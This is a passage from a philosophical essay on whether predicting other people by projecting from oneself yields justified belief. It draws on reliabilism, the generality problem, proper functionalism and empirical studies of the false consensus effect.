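Internalists reply that a person who has no reason to trust a reliable process is right only by luck. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel 2012) discusses their two best-known examples. Laurence BonJour's Amanda is clairvoyant about certain subjects. Her beliefs about them come to her out of nowhere and are nearly always true, but she has never checked any. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp doesn't know that a device implanted in his head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them without asking where they come from.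 Most people hesitate to say that either of them gains knowledge this way. BonJour argues that Amanda cannot tell her beliefs from stray hunches, and an internalist could say the same of Helen if she has never wondered whether Marek is like her.

Goldman shares the intuition about Amanda and Truetemp but explains it away. He thinks people judge a belief by comparing the way it was formed with familiar examples of good and bad thinking, and clairvoyance resembles none of the good ones. Nagel points out that this explains why we might hesitate, but not why we would react negatively. Goldman's explanation also suggests that people would judge Helen's belief more favorably, because putting oneself in someone's place is as familiar as remembering.

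Nagel's own reply is more useful. Truetemp's belief forms in two stages. The device supplies a thought, and then he accepts it. The device is reliable, but uncritically accepting any odd thought that comes to mind is not, so the whole process is unreliable even though its results happen to be true. Self-projection also has an acceptance stage, when Helen moves from "I would be humiliated" to "he is humiliated". If she would make that move about anyone, including a toddler or a man she knows to be sedated, her success with Marek is partly luck. If she would hold back when the other person seemed very different, her acceptance is fairly reliable, even if she couldn't explain why she holds back.

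The internalist requirement may also be easy for Helen to meet. Roush notes that someone who deliberately imagines another person's situation can usually give some account of why she reached her conclusion. The requirement is much harder to meet when the matching happens below awareness, as it may in mirror neurons, which fire both when a person performs an action and when she watches someone else perform it. Having a good reason is also not enough to justify a belief. In the 3:AM interview *thinking about mindreading mirroring and embedded cognition et al*, Goldman says that a belief is unjustified if a person reaches it from excellent evidence by wishful thinking or a random procedure.

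Roush prefers a different externalist theory, which concerns knowledge and not justification. To know that p, a person must believe p, p must be true, and the belief must track the truth in two ways:

- Pr(she does not believe p | p is false) > 0.95
- Pr(she believes p | p is true) > 0.95

This theory can lead to a different conclusion about self-projection from Goldman's. Suppose that nine in ten people who miss a promotion are humiliated, and that Helen, who would be humiliated whatever the details, assumes that all of them are. She is right 90 per cent of the time, which a reliabilist might accept as justification. But if Marek were the one in ten who was relieved, she would still believe that he was humiliated, so she fails the first condition completely. Even in the nine cases where she is right, she does not know by Roush's standard that the person is humiliated. To meet that standard,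 she would have to adjust what she imagines to fit what she knows about Marek's case. A common origin can make two people's typical reactions match, but it does not make one of them notice when the other's circumstances are unusual.

### Which process has to be reliable?

Helen's thinking about Marek this afternoon happens once and produces one belief, so it can't have a success rate. A reliabilist must instead assess the type of process it belongs to, but it belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate the difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* with a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple. She is using vision, identifying a tree, judging by the shape of a leaf, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types differ greatly in reliability, so we can't use reliabilism to judge whether her belief is justified until we specify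 which type counts.

Suppose Helen now predicts that an extra £3,000 a year would persuade Marek to stay. We can describe what she is doing as projecting, as projecting onto an adult human, or as projecting onto an adult human about money. Imagine that projecting succeeds 50 per cent of the time overall, counting people's projections onto cats and babies, 75 per cent of the time with adult humans, and 55 per cent of the time with adult humans about money. Her belief then looks justified under the second description but little better than a guess under the third, even though both describe the same prediction about Marek.

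A very broad type gives careful and careless projections the same standing. A very narrow one, such as Helen's projecting onto Marek about this pay rise, may have only one instance. Richard Feldman argued that a type with one instance would be perfectly reliable if the belief was true and perfectly unreliable if it was false, so every true belief would be justified. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, answers that reliability is a tendency rather than a track record, so a thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it. The reliability of Helen's projection therefore depends on how often it would give true beliefs over a suitable range of cases, even if it happens only once. This deals with the single case, but we still have to decide which cases belong in the range.

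Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must pick out types by a general principle rather than case by case, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and not bring in another theory of justification under a different name. They argue that everyday categories fail because they are too numerous and too broad. For example, a quick glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves.

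Alston looked to psychology for a single type, the function from inputs to beliefs that is actually operating in a person's mind. Conee and Feldman reply that many such functions operate at once. When a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all three descriptions are physically correct. Similarly, Helen's prediction about the pay rise could show how she thinks about Marek, about colleagues and about money.

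Choosing the narrowest function, defined by every detail that affected the belief, gives a single type but has a strange result. Conee and Feldman describe a man who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he takes to be the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the leaf is from an elm. If only elm leaves have that many notches, the narrow process never fails, and his numerology justifies his belief as well as a botanist's training would. Likewise, if everyone who has just been through exactly what Marek has is humiliated, Helen's belief that he is humiliated comes from a perfectly reliable process, whether she imagined herself in his place or consulted a horoscope. Her justification would then not depend on any likeness between their minds.

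Helen may think in the same way whether or not the person she is predicting is like her. A defender of shared origin might describe her process as projecting onto people relevantly like oneself, which is reliable almost by definition, but that description depends on a fact about Marek and not on how she forms beliefs. It seems better to consider whether the people she usually predicts are like her. Conee and Feldman adopt, for the sake of argument, Alston's suggestion that a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths in the sorts of situation people typically encounter. If most of the people Helen meets are like her in the relevant ways, her projecting is reliable, and she can be justified in a false belief about someone unusual. This still leaves several types of projecting to choose from, but her justification then depends on the people she usually predicts and not on Marek alone.

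Conee and Feldman call the prospects for solving the generality problem "worse than bleak", but others disagree. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) examines Juan Comesaña's proposal that reliabilists should identify the process by what the belief is based on. Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem. If Helen defends her belief by saying that she is usually right about people like Marek, she too has to decide which people and which questions to count, so hybrid simulation doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013), Conee replies that process reliabilism has its own version. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), Olsson treats a major part of the issue as empirical, because it concerns how often people agree in their assessments of reliability.

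Theories of how people understand minds might also help to draw the boundaries. In *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, Michaelian (2009) considers experiments in which people make systematic mistakes about their own mental states. These suggest that introspection is unreliable, but Michaelian argues that current theories of mindreading, including versions of simulation theory and theory-theory, give us reason to define introspection so that it comes out reliable. Self-projection also involves introspection, since Helen has to identify her own imagined reaction, so a better account of the mechanism could narrow the choice of types for self-projection too.

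### Reasons for doubt, and checking the likeness

Even if self-projection initially justifies Helen's belief, new information can remove that justification. Philosophers call such information a defeater. Hearing Marek laugh with relief on the phone would give her evidence that her conclusion is false. If she learns instead that he has twice turned down promotions elsewhere, she has reason to doubt that he weighs promotions as she does, although he may still be humiliated.

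Defeaters of this kind make beliefs about likeness relevant even to pure simulation. Helen can start out justified without believing that Marek is like her, but she can't go on trusting her projection once she has good reason to think he isn't. She would then need further support, such as evidence that the difference doesn't affect this decision. Her simulation would then be hybrid, because it would rely partly on a theory.

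Checking the likeness seems to require knowing what Marek thinks and feels, which is what Helen wanted to find out. This is a serious worry if projecting from herself is her only method. Suppose she checks her past projections against how people had felt, but learns how they had felt only by projecting again. She would find perfect agreement however badly she had misjudged them.

But Sober's incremental question allows Helen to start with some opinions about other people's minds, and she can check the likeness against those without first knowing Marek's mind. This answers the worry as long as those opinions came from evidence other than self-projection. Predictions about behaviour are easier to check, since Helen can wait to see whether Marek resigns, though if he does, she still won't know whether humiliation was the reason.

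### What a history could add

On one reading of the defence, a common origin matters only as evidence that two minds are alike. The likelihood argument from common ancestry supports this reading, which implies that better evidence can replace origin. If Helen has compared her choices with Marek's over two hundred decisions about work, learning that they had the same teachers should hardly change her confidence about decisions of that kind. Learning this could still matter for kinds of decisions she has not compared, because a common cause gives her some reason to expect the match to continue, while two unrelated processes might agree only on the decisions she sampled.

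Proper functionalists give history a larger role. They hold that a belief has warrant, a standing close to justification, only if the process that produced it works as it is supposed to and has the function of producing true beliefs. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, breaks an influential version by Alvin Plantinga into four conditions:

1. The process is functioning normally.
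2. It is operating in normal conditions.
3. Its function is to form true beliefs.
4. It reliably does so when it functions normally in normal conditions.

Michael Bergmann dropped the second condition in his account of justification to allow for a person whose brain aliens have put in a vat and fed with false experiences. Nearly all her perceptual beliefs are false, but they seem as justified as ours. Bergmann can count them as justified because her faculties still work properly and would be reliable in normal conditions. Graham treats Bergmann's justification as the lowest of five grades of warrant. The second grade restores the condition Bergmann dropped. The third requires that the belief be true because the process worked, the fourth that it could not easily have been false, and the fifth that it could not have been false at all.

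Graham's *Warrant, functions, history* ties a trait's function to its history. A trait has a function if it has an effect that benefits the organism and the trait exists or persists because of that benefit. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but we have them because they pump blood, so only pumping is their function. A trait functions normally when it works the way it did when it acquired its function, and normal conditions are the circumstances in which it acquired that function. A surgeon could keep a heart beating in a dish, where it would function normally without pumping any blood.

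Suppose that self-projection persisted among Helen's ancestors because it gave them true beliefs about their companions. Its normal conditions would then include companions whose minds worked much like theirs, since that similarity is why it succeeded. On this account, the history of Helen's own ability to project warrants her belief. Her common origin with Marek matters less directly, by making him the kind of target for which the ability developed. The defence from shared origin tends not to distinguish these two histories.

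The account also depends on why self-projection persisted. Deonna and Nanay note that people simulate others to coordinate their movements with them, and sometimes just for enjoyment. If self-projection persisted for such reasons, it may not have the function of producing true beliefs, however accurate it is. Having that function doesn't guarantee reliability either. Graham points out that the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although almost none of them do, and therefore requires that a process have the function of forming true beliefs *reliably*.

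Graham accepts that functions can come from natural selection, from trial-and-error learning, in which a habit persists because it brought good results, and from the way a living body repairs the organs that keep it alive. Helen's habit of not projecting onto people who seem very different from her could acquire a function through learning, if she kept it because it saved her from mistakes. Graham gives a similar account of the ability to understand and filter what other people say, and holds that this ability produces initially warranted beliefs when it works normally.

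Graham suggests that even a manufactured system such as the android Data in *Star Trek* could have parts with functions, if it organises and maintains itself. Training a language model is also a feedback process, since it keeps the changes that improve the model's performance. But a natural function must benefit the system itself. Graham discusses clay crystals that build dams in streams and so produce more crystals, and concludes that dam-building is not their function because nothing is good or bad for a crystal. It is at least as hard to say whether anything is good or bad for a language model. Its developers could still give it a function by designing it for a purpose, as the builders of a plane do.

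### A duplicate with no history

Epistemologists often test proper functionalism on Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Suppose lightning creates such a copy of Marek. The copy shares no ancestors, teachers or past with Helen, but it has exactly Marek's decision process, so she will predict its behaviour as accurately as she predicts Marek's.

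If shared origin is only evidence of likeness, its absence need not weaken Helen's belief. Knowing that the copy is exact gives her better evidence of likeness than any shared history could. But if she knows only that something shaped like a man has come out of a swamp, she lacks her usual reason to expect a mind like hers, and should stop projecting until she has watched it for a while. Graham can also allow her belief some warrant, since her own capacity still has its history and works normally.

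But Graham thinks that Swampman has no mind at first, because thoughts must be connected to what they are about by more than accident. On that view, Helen could be right that the copy will slam the door but wrong that it is humiliated. Many philosophers would say instead that a perfect copy of Marek's brain must have Marek's feelings, in which case Helen is right about both.

A copy of Helen is a harder test, because now the inferrer is the one without a history. Ernest Sosa, David Copp and Sanford Goldberg have objected that such a being could form beliefs as well as anyone else, so warrant cannot depend on how its faculties came about. Graham replies that its faculties could acquire functions fairly quickly, through learning or by helping to keep it alive. Graham also argues that its beliefs at the first moment are worse than they look, because it seems to remember conversations that never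 happened and conclusions it never reasoned its way to.

A reliabilist can agree about that first moment, but for a different reason. Self-projection starts from beliefs about the target's situation, and the copy's beliefs about Marek come from a lightning bolt, which is not a reliable process. The two views diverge if the copy then meets Marek, listens to him describe his morning and puts itself in his place before its faculties have had time to acquire functions. It now has good information and its method is as accurate as Helen's, so a reliabilist can call its belief about him justified, while Graham must say that the belief has no warrant yet. The reliabilist verdict seems more plausible, because the missing history makes no difference to how well the copy responds to what Marek tells it. The person in the vat is still a reason to take proper functionalism seriously, but that case is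 about judging a good method in bad conditions, and does not show that an equally good method is worse if it has no history.

### A relative whose machinery has changed

Suppose Helen has an identical twin, Ruth, who grew up with her but has since had a brain injury that changed how she reacts to losses. Hardly anyone could share more of Helen's origin. Yet if Ruth misses a promotion and Helen expects her to be humiliated, Helen may well be wrong despite their shared origin.

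If Helen doesn't know about the injury, her false belief may still be justified. For a reliabilist, this depends on which process is relevant. Projecting onto a twin is presumably reliable in most cases, but projecting onto people with this injury is not. On Graham's account, Helen's capacity for projection is working normally, but Ruth is arguably no longer the kind of target for which it developed. If so, Helen's belief has the lowest grade of warrant but not the next.

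Once a doctor tells Helen about Ruth's injury, Helen has a reason to doubt her predictions about Ruth, and their shared childhood does not remove it. She needs to know whether the injury affects the kind of decision she is predicting. Ruth may react to money quite differently now and still choose the same food and friends, in which case Helen can still predict those choices from her own.

A physical change need not alter a decision process. Imagine that surgeons replace the damaged tissue with an implant that restores all of Ruth's old reactions. Sober's argument from parsimony would no longer favour attributing Helen's mental states to Ruth, because the two women would have different machinery. But Helen would predict Ruth's actions as accurately as she did before the injury, and once she had seen enough of her predictions come true, she would have good reason to trust them again.

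## How alike people are and how well they predict one another from themselves

After her injury, Ruth differs from Helen more sharply than most people do, and the difference is better documented. Helen mostly predicts colleagues, neighbours and strangers, so how useful it is to predict them from herself depends on how much ordinary people differ and how often such predictions are right. Evolutionary theory gives some reason to expect human minds to be alike, but anthropologists have found large differences in what people choose. Social psychologists have measured how well students predict other students from themselves.

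### Complex machinery and simple differences

In 1990 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that sexual reproduction keeps complex adaptations nearly universal within a species. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, depends on many genes working together. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, which soon breaks up any combination of rare genes.

A mental mechanism that needs many genes can work in nearly everyone only if nearly everyone carries all of them. Suppose a mechanism needs twenty genes, each inherited independently of the others. If 90 per cent of people carry each gene, only about 12 per cent carry all twenty. Even if 99 per cent carry each gene, almost one person in five lacks at least one.

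This still allows for simpler differences. A single gene can switch development between two designs that everyone carries, which is roughly how the sexes come to differ. Genes can also change how strongly a mechanism responds without removing any of its parts, and twin studies attribute a substantial share of personality differences to genes. Marek therefore almost certainly has the machinery that produces humiliation in Helen, but it may take a much worse setback to trigger it in him.

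Critics such as the philosopher David Buller add that selection can keep two psychological types in the same population if each does better when it is rare. Whether this applies to decision-making depends on what people gain or lose by resembling their neighbours.

### Could projection make people alike?

The philosopher Roy Sorensen has argued that self-projection, or using one's own mind as a model of others, may have made people alike. The method works better the more someone resembles the people they are predicting, so it works best for average people. If good predictors have more children, and the children inherit their way of thinking, the next generation contains more average people. Projection then works even better, and the process repeats until people are very similar. Sorensen regards this as a partial solution to the problem of other minds.

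Suppose a share p of the population reacts to setbacks in one way, the rest react in another way, and everyone predicts by self-projection. People of the first type are right about a randomly chosen person with probability p, and people of the second type with probability 1 − p. If each correct prediction brings a benefit b, the first type has an advantage of b(2p − 1). This is positive whenever the first type is in the majority, so its share grows, and its advantage grows too.

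However, being predictable can be harmful, because a rival who foresees Marek's next move can exploit it. If each correct prediction harms the target by c, the advantage becomes (b − c)(2p − 1). When c is larger than b, the minority does better and selection pushes the population towards an even mixture. Sorensen's process therefore works only if correct predictions do more good than harm overall, as they might among people who mostly cooperate. The process is also weaker if people can predict from theory, since someone who knows she is unusual can correct for it. Because the process favours whichever reaction is already common, two isolated populations could each become uniform and still differ from each other.

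### When selection favours projection

Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019), in *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, approach the matter from the other direction. They begin with individuals who are largely alike and ask when selection would favour using one's own decision process to predict others. In their game-theoretic model, an actor responds to something in its surroundings, such as an aggressive rival, while an observer watches. The observer gains if it responds well to what the actor does, for instance by staying out of the fight and taking the food. Observers inherit one of three strategies:

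- A fixed observer is born with a response to each social cue and cannot change it.
- An associative observer learns its responses from experience of watching others.
- A simulative observer uses what it has learned as an actor to work out what it would do in the actor's place, and responds to that.

Strategies that earn more become more common. The payoffs are easiest to compare when individuals know by instinct how to act in their own case. The fixed strategy then earns a fraction 1/(1 + v) of the maximum payoff, where v is how fast the environment changes relative to the death rate. The associative strategy earns pl/(1 + v + pl), where p measures how often individuals get useful experience as observers and l is how fast they learn. The simulative strategy's payoff does not depend on v, p or l.

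With v = 4 and l = 10, for example, the fixed strategy earns 20 per cent of the maximum. The associative strategy earns 44 per cent if p is 0.4, but only 9 per cent if p is 0.05. Simulation therefore does best in changeable environments where individuals learn little from watching others. It also does relatively better when there are more kinds of situation to learn about.

Simulation is risky because an observer that imagines fighting may start to fight. Mafessoni and Lachmann let selection act on how strongly observers suppress such responses. In the cases they tested, the observer still accidentally copied the actor in 0.5 to 2 per cent of encounters, because stronger suppression would have made its inferences less accurate or blocked useful actions of its own. They suggest that contagious distress and contagious yawning are by-products of simulation, like this accidental copying. These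 errors resemble the failures of quarantining that simulation theorists expect, except that here the imagined state affects what the observer does.

In another version, any two individuals had a 50 per cent chance of responding differently to the same situation. Simulators then misread half of the actors they met, and simulation did better than association in a smaller range of conditions. It still did better where the environment changed quickly and social experience was scarce. This was because the differences also hurt associative observers, who had to learn how each kind of individual behaves. When individuals met others like themselves twice as often, simulation regained some of its advantage.

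This result weakens the argument that self-projection must usually work because people evolved to use it. Selection favours the best available method, and in this model that method could be wrong at least half the time, which is too often to satisfy a reliabilist.

### What upbringing adds

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had based most of their claims about human nature on an unusual group, people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Part of their evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

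In the ultimatum game, students in industrialised countries typically offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money and often reject offers below 20 per cent. When Henrich and other researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer, so an American student who expected them to reject one because she would do so herself would usually be wrong. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half.

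Tooby and Cosmides can accept these findings, because the same inherited machinery will produce different choices if people grow up learning different norms. But self-projection uses the developed decision process, including everything learned during upbringing. The student could try to treat Machiguenga norms as part of the situation she imagines, but she would have to know what they are, and she would then be relying mostly on theory-based prediction. Evidence that all humans share a basic design therefore supports the first step of the defence only for reactions that depend little on what people have learned.

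The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that mind-reading is a cultural skill, which children learn from adults much as they learn to read print. In her view, even the tendency to catch other people's feelings develops through social interaction, as when a parent mirrors a baby's expression. Some of the evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s. The earliest signers had few signs for mental states, and as adults they did worse than younger signers on tests of understanding false beliefs. They improved after they learned more of those signs.

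Opponents of this view point to experiments in which infants under two seemed to expect a person with a false belief to act on it, well before anyone could have taught them much about beliefs. Several of those results have failed to replicate, so researchers still disagree about the age at which the ability appears.

If Heyes is right, shared origin still matters, but teaching produces much of the likeness between people that the usual defence attributes to evolution. Adults who teach children to talk about shame or disappointment also teach them when such feelings are appropriate. This could make members of a community more alike, and so make projection more accurate among them, without helping anyone predict people from elsewhere.

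### The false consensus effect

Most studies of the accuracy of projection have looked at people who grew up in similar surroundings. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories ending in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket reveals that he has filmed the reader praising the shop and asks to use the film in an advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would make each choice, then said which they would make themselves.

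A later experiment gave 80 students a real choice. The experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still receive credit for taking part. After deciding in private, they estimated how many others would agree.

| Choice | Share of participants who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who did not |
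|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the film to be used | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine, not contest it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real choice) | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Wear "Repent" (real choice) | 50% | 64% | 23% |

In every row, people who made a choice gave a higher estimate of how common it was than people who did not. Ross and colleagues called this difference the false consensus effect. Despite its name, it can occur even when people underestimate how many others agree with them. Of the students, 80 per cent preferred to write alone, but they estimated their share at only 67 per cent. The 20 per cent who preferred group work made a larger error, estimating that 54 per cent of their peers would choose as they did.

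Another 80 students answered a questionnaire about their habits, tastes, fears and expectations, and the difference went in the predicted direction on 32 of 34 items. It was largest for predictions about politics. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within ten years thought that 63 per cent of students agreed, while the others put the figure at 35 per cent. There were no significant differences for everyday activities such as playing tennis, possibly because students can see who plays tennis and so rely less on their own case.

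According to *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), the effect tends to be larger when people can interpret the options in different ways. Two students may disagree about whether most people are "competitive" because one is thinking of sport and the other of exams. Their inputs would then differ, even if their decision processes were the same.

Ross and colleagues also found that people drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who had chosen differently from them. Students who refused to wear the board thought that agreeing to wear it revealed much more about a person than refusing did, while students who agreed saw little difference. People who see their own reaction as the normal one may therefore blame a wrong prediction on the other person's odd personality and keep predicting others from themselves.

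### One's own choice as a sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989, and again in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), that this pattern need not be a mistake. Two people each draw one chip from a bag of blue and red chips to estimate the proportion of blue ones. If one draws blue and the other draws red, they should give different estimates, although at least one of them must be wrong. A student's own decision about the sandwich board is likewise a draw from the population of students. If one draw should not change the estimate, neither should the next, and nobody could learn anything from even 100,000 draws.

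The size of the change depends on what the person believed beforehand. Suppose a student has no idea what share of students, θ, would wear the board, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her best estimate is then 1/2. If she finds that she would wear it, Bayes's rule makes each value of θ more probable in proportion to θ itself, because her agreement is more likely when agreement is common. The new probability density is 2θ, and the new best estimate is its average:

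∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3

If she would refuse, the same reasoning gives 1/3. In general, if k of n people agree, the estimate should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). Rational estimates by those who agree and those who refuse would differ by 33 percentage points, close to the 29 points that Ross and colleagues found, averaged over the two signs, when students faced the real choice.

This shows that the gap could be rational, but students rarely start out knowing nothing about other students. If someone has already seen n others choose, her own choice should make a difference of only 1/(n + 3) to her estimate. After ten others, that is about 8 percentage points. Whether the students' estimates were reasonable therefore depends on what else they knew, which Ross and colleagues did not measure.

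Dawes also shows that projecting can improve accuracy on average while making some people less accurate. Suppose three people answer two yes-or-no questions. Two of them say no to the first and yes to the second, and the third does the opposite. If everyone guesses 1/2 for the share of yes answers, the average squared error is 1/36. If they guess 5/9 when they said yes themselves and 4/9 when they said no, the average falls by about 11 per cent, to 2/81. The guesses become more accurate for the two people in the majority but less accurate for the third. None of them can tell from their own answers alone whether they are in the majority.

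### Too little projection, and too much

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked participants to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students, or their spouse. Hoch then compared the weight participants gave to their own attitudes with the weight that would have produced the most accurate predictions. Overall, 65 per cent would have predicted more accurately if they had given their own attitudes more weight.

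Sixty-three per cent of those predicting consumers projected too much, compared with 16 per cent of those predicting fellow students and 24 per cent of those predicting a spouse. Dawes notes that business students' own answers were negatively related to those of consumers, so the students would have done better to assume that consumers thought the opposite of what they did. People predicting fellow students or a spouse often did better by projecting, even when they overestimated agreement, because they had trouble finding other useful information and applying it consistently.

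Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, looked for projection that Dawes's argument could not justify. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of people in general would agree. Some students read a warning about the bias, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, and some got both. None of this significantly reduced projection, although seeing the true percentages cut the average error from about 22 percentage points to about 19. Knowing the true percentage for one statement helps little in estimating the next, so the failure of feedback to reduce projection is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem.

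The students' own answers contained some information about the national percentages, correlating with them at .18 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would justify estimates about six points higher for statements a student agreed with than for those she rejected. The average gap in estimates between people who agreed and people who disagreed was nine to thirteen points, depending on the condition. The students therefore projected too much, but their estimates would have been worse if they had not projected at all. The estimates correlated at .07 with the national percentages, and this fell to .01 once Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

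Sorensen points out that predicting others from oneself works best for average people, so students with unusual opinions should have projected less than students with typical ones. They projected just as much, apparently because people do not know how average they are.

In Krueger and Clement's second experiment, 97 students estimated what percentage of people would agree with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". They also learned how one other person, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. That answer was statistically as informative as their own, yet a student's own answer made a difference of 21 points to the final estimate, while the other person's made a difference of less than 10.

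The third experiment used the sandwich board again. Students estimated how many people at Stanford had agreed to wear it, first with no information and then after hearing that one, three and finally twenty randomly chosen participants had all agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the board gave estimates 20 points higher than those who would have refused. That gap was not too large by the formula for complete ignorance. After twenty agreements it should have shrunk to about 4 points, but it was still 15. Those who would have refused estimated that only 52 per cent had agreed, although twenty agreements out of twenty would justify an estimate above 90 per cent.

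Other students did the same task with chips from an urn. After seeing one blue chip, three-quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue. People who ignore a single chip are unlikely to have worked out the statistical value of their own single choice. Krueger and Clement conclude that projection that matches Bayes's rule may do so by luck. Dawes accepts that people show a truly false consensus effect when they give their own response more weight than someone else's.

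People keep projecting even when they have better evidence, which should trouble a reliabilist. Like Truetemp, they too readily accept what the method gives them. Trying not to project does not always help. The American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect* describes research in which marketers tried to suppress their own preferences when predicting consumers. Those with firm preferences projected less as a result, but those with uncertain preferences projected more.

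### In-groups and out-groups

People rely less on themselves to predict others whom they regard as belonging to a different group. Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, combined earlier research on how closely people's descriptions of a group match their descriptions of themselves. As Riketta and Sacramento (2008) report in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*, the average correlation across 48 studies was .46 for groups the person belonged to and .13 for other groups.

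This would be a sensible way to limit projection if group boundaries followed real differences. But Robbins and Krueger found that people projected more strongly onto in-groups created in the laboratory than onto in-groups based on real social categories. Laboratory groups often rest on a trivial or random division, so their members share no more history with one another than with anyone else in the room.

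Riketta and Sacramento also showed that people's willingness to project onto another group depends on whether it cooperates or competes with their own. In two experiments, they described the relationship between the participants' group and another group as either cooperative or competitive. Participants judged the other group to be more like themselves when the relationship was cooperative. The groups were imaginary teams in a business in one experiment and psychology departments at two universities in the other. Competition between two departments doesn't make their members less alike, and may even arise because both want the same things.

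The boundaries also move with the topic. In *Cognitive Empathy*, Spaulding gives the example of a runner who regards other runners as her group when the subject is hobbies, but political progressives when it is politics. This could improve her predictions, since shared politics is a better guide to someone's vote than shared exercise. However, the correlations measure how much people project, not how often they are right. Helen may stop projecting onto a rival firm's staff because she dislikes them, even though they would react to a missed promotion as she would.

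### Owners and buyers

Some prediction failures are unrelated to group boundaries. People fail to foresee the endowment effect in themselves, as the experiments with coffee mugs showed, and they make a similar mistake about others. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) reports that owners and buyers both overestimated how close the other side's valuation would be to their own. Owners therefore expected buyers to pay more than they would, and buyers expected owners to accept less than they would.

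In experiments of this kind, researchers usually choose at random who receives the object, so owners and buyers do not differ systematically in ancestry, upbringing or character. If they changed places, each would probably value the object much as the other does now. Their decision processes are alike in the relevant way, so the error again comes from the inputs.

Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, offers another explanation for part of the pattern. People tend to overestimate what others will pay for goods in general, so owners would be too optimistic about buyers even if they were not projecting. This tendency less easily explains why buyers underestimate what owners will demand.

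Most people have both bought and sold things, yet *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) describes how hard people find it to learn about the effect of ownership, and how the misunderstanding can lead to hostility. A buyer who cannot see why an owner asks so much may think the owner is greedy. *On the Reduction of Self-Other Asymmetries* (Krueger, 2002) treats these empathy gaps as exceptions to a general rule that projection makes judgements of others more accurate. They matter particularly for the defence from shared origin, because closer kinship or a more similar upbringing would not remove them.

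### Which questions shared origin helps with

Participants in most of these experiments estimated percentages in a population, whereas Helen wants to predict how one person, Marek, will react. Suppose a share θ of people would react one way and the rest another. If Helen and Marek are drawn independently from that population, her reaction matches his with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². If she knew which reaction was more common, she could instead ignore her own and predict that one.

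| Share with the more common reaction | Chance that projection is right | Chance that predicting the common reaction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

Projection is very accurate for reactions that common ancestry has made nearly universal, such as thirst and pain. A shared upbringing can also make a reaction nearly universal within a community, such as finding a particular offer insulting. Projecting that reaction onto someone who grew up elsewhere may be inaccurate.

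Psychologists rarely test questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, because they need enough people on each side to compare. Krueger and Clement deliberately left out statements that more than 80 per cent or fewer than 20 per cent of people endorse. Experiments on false consensus therefore mostly leave out the many easy predictions people make every day, and probably make projection look less reliable than it is overall.

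Where a community is divided, projection is a poor guide to any one person. In the sandwich-board experiment, 60 per cent of the students agreed to wear a sign. A student who projected her own choice onto another student picked at random would have been right only about 52 per cent of the time, even though Stanford undergraduates have much in common. Her choice is still useful for estimating the percentage, especially if others contribute theirs, because averaging many projections works rather like a survey. The research blog Data Colada describes a study of grocery shopping in which people's estimates leaned towards what they had bought themselves, but the average of everyone's estimates correlated at .95 with the truth.

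Projection can be more accurate than the table suggests if two people share more than membership of the same population. If their reactions have a correlation of r, the chance of a match rises by 2rθ(1 − θ). Suppose that 60 per cent of people in Marek's position feel humiliated, and that Helen's and Marek's reactions have a correlation of 0.3 because both have spent six years under the same head of department. Helen's projection is then right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if she always predicted humiliation. If the correlation were below about 0.17, always predicting humiliation would be more accurate.

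## Telling preferences from errors when behaviour fits both

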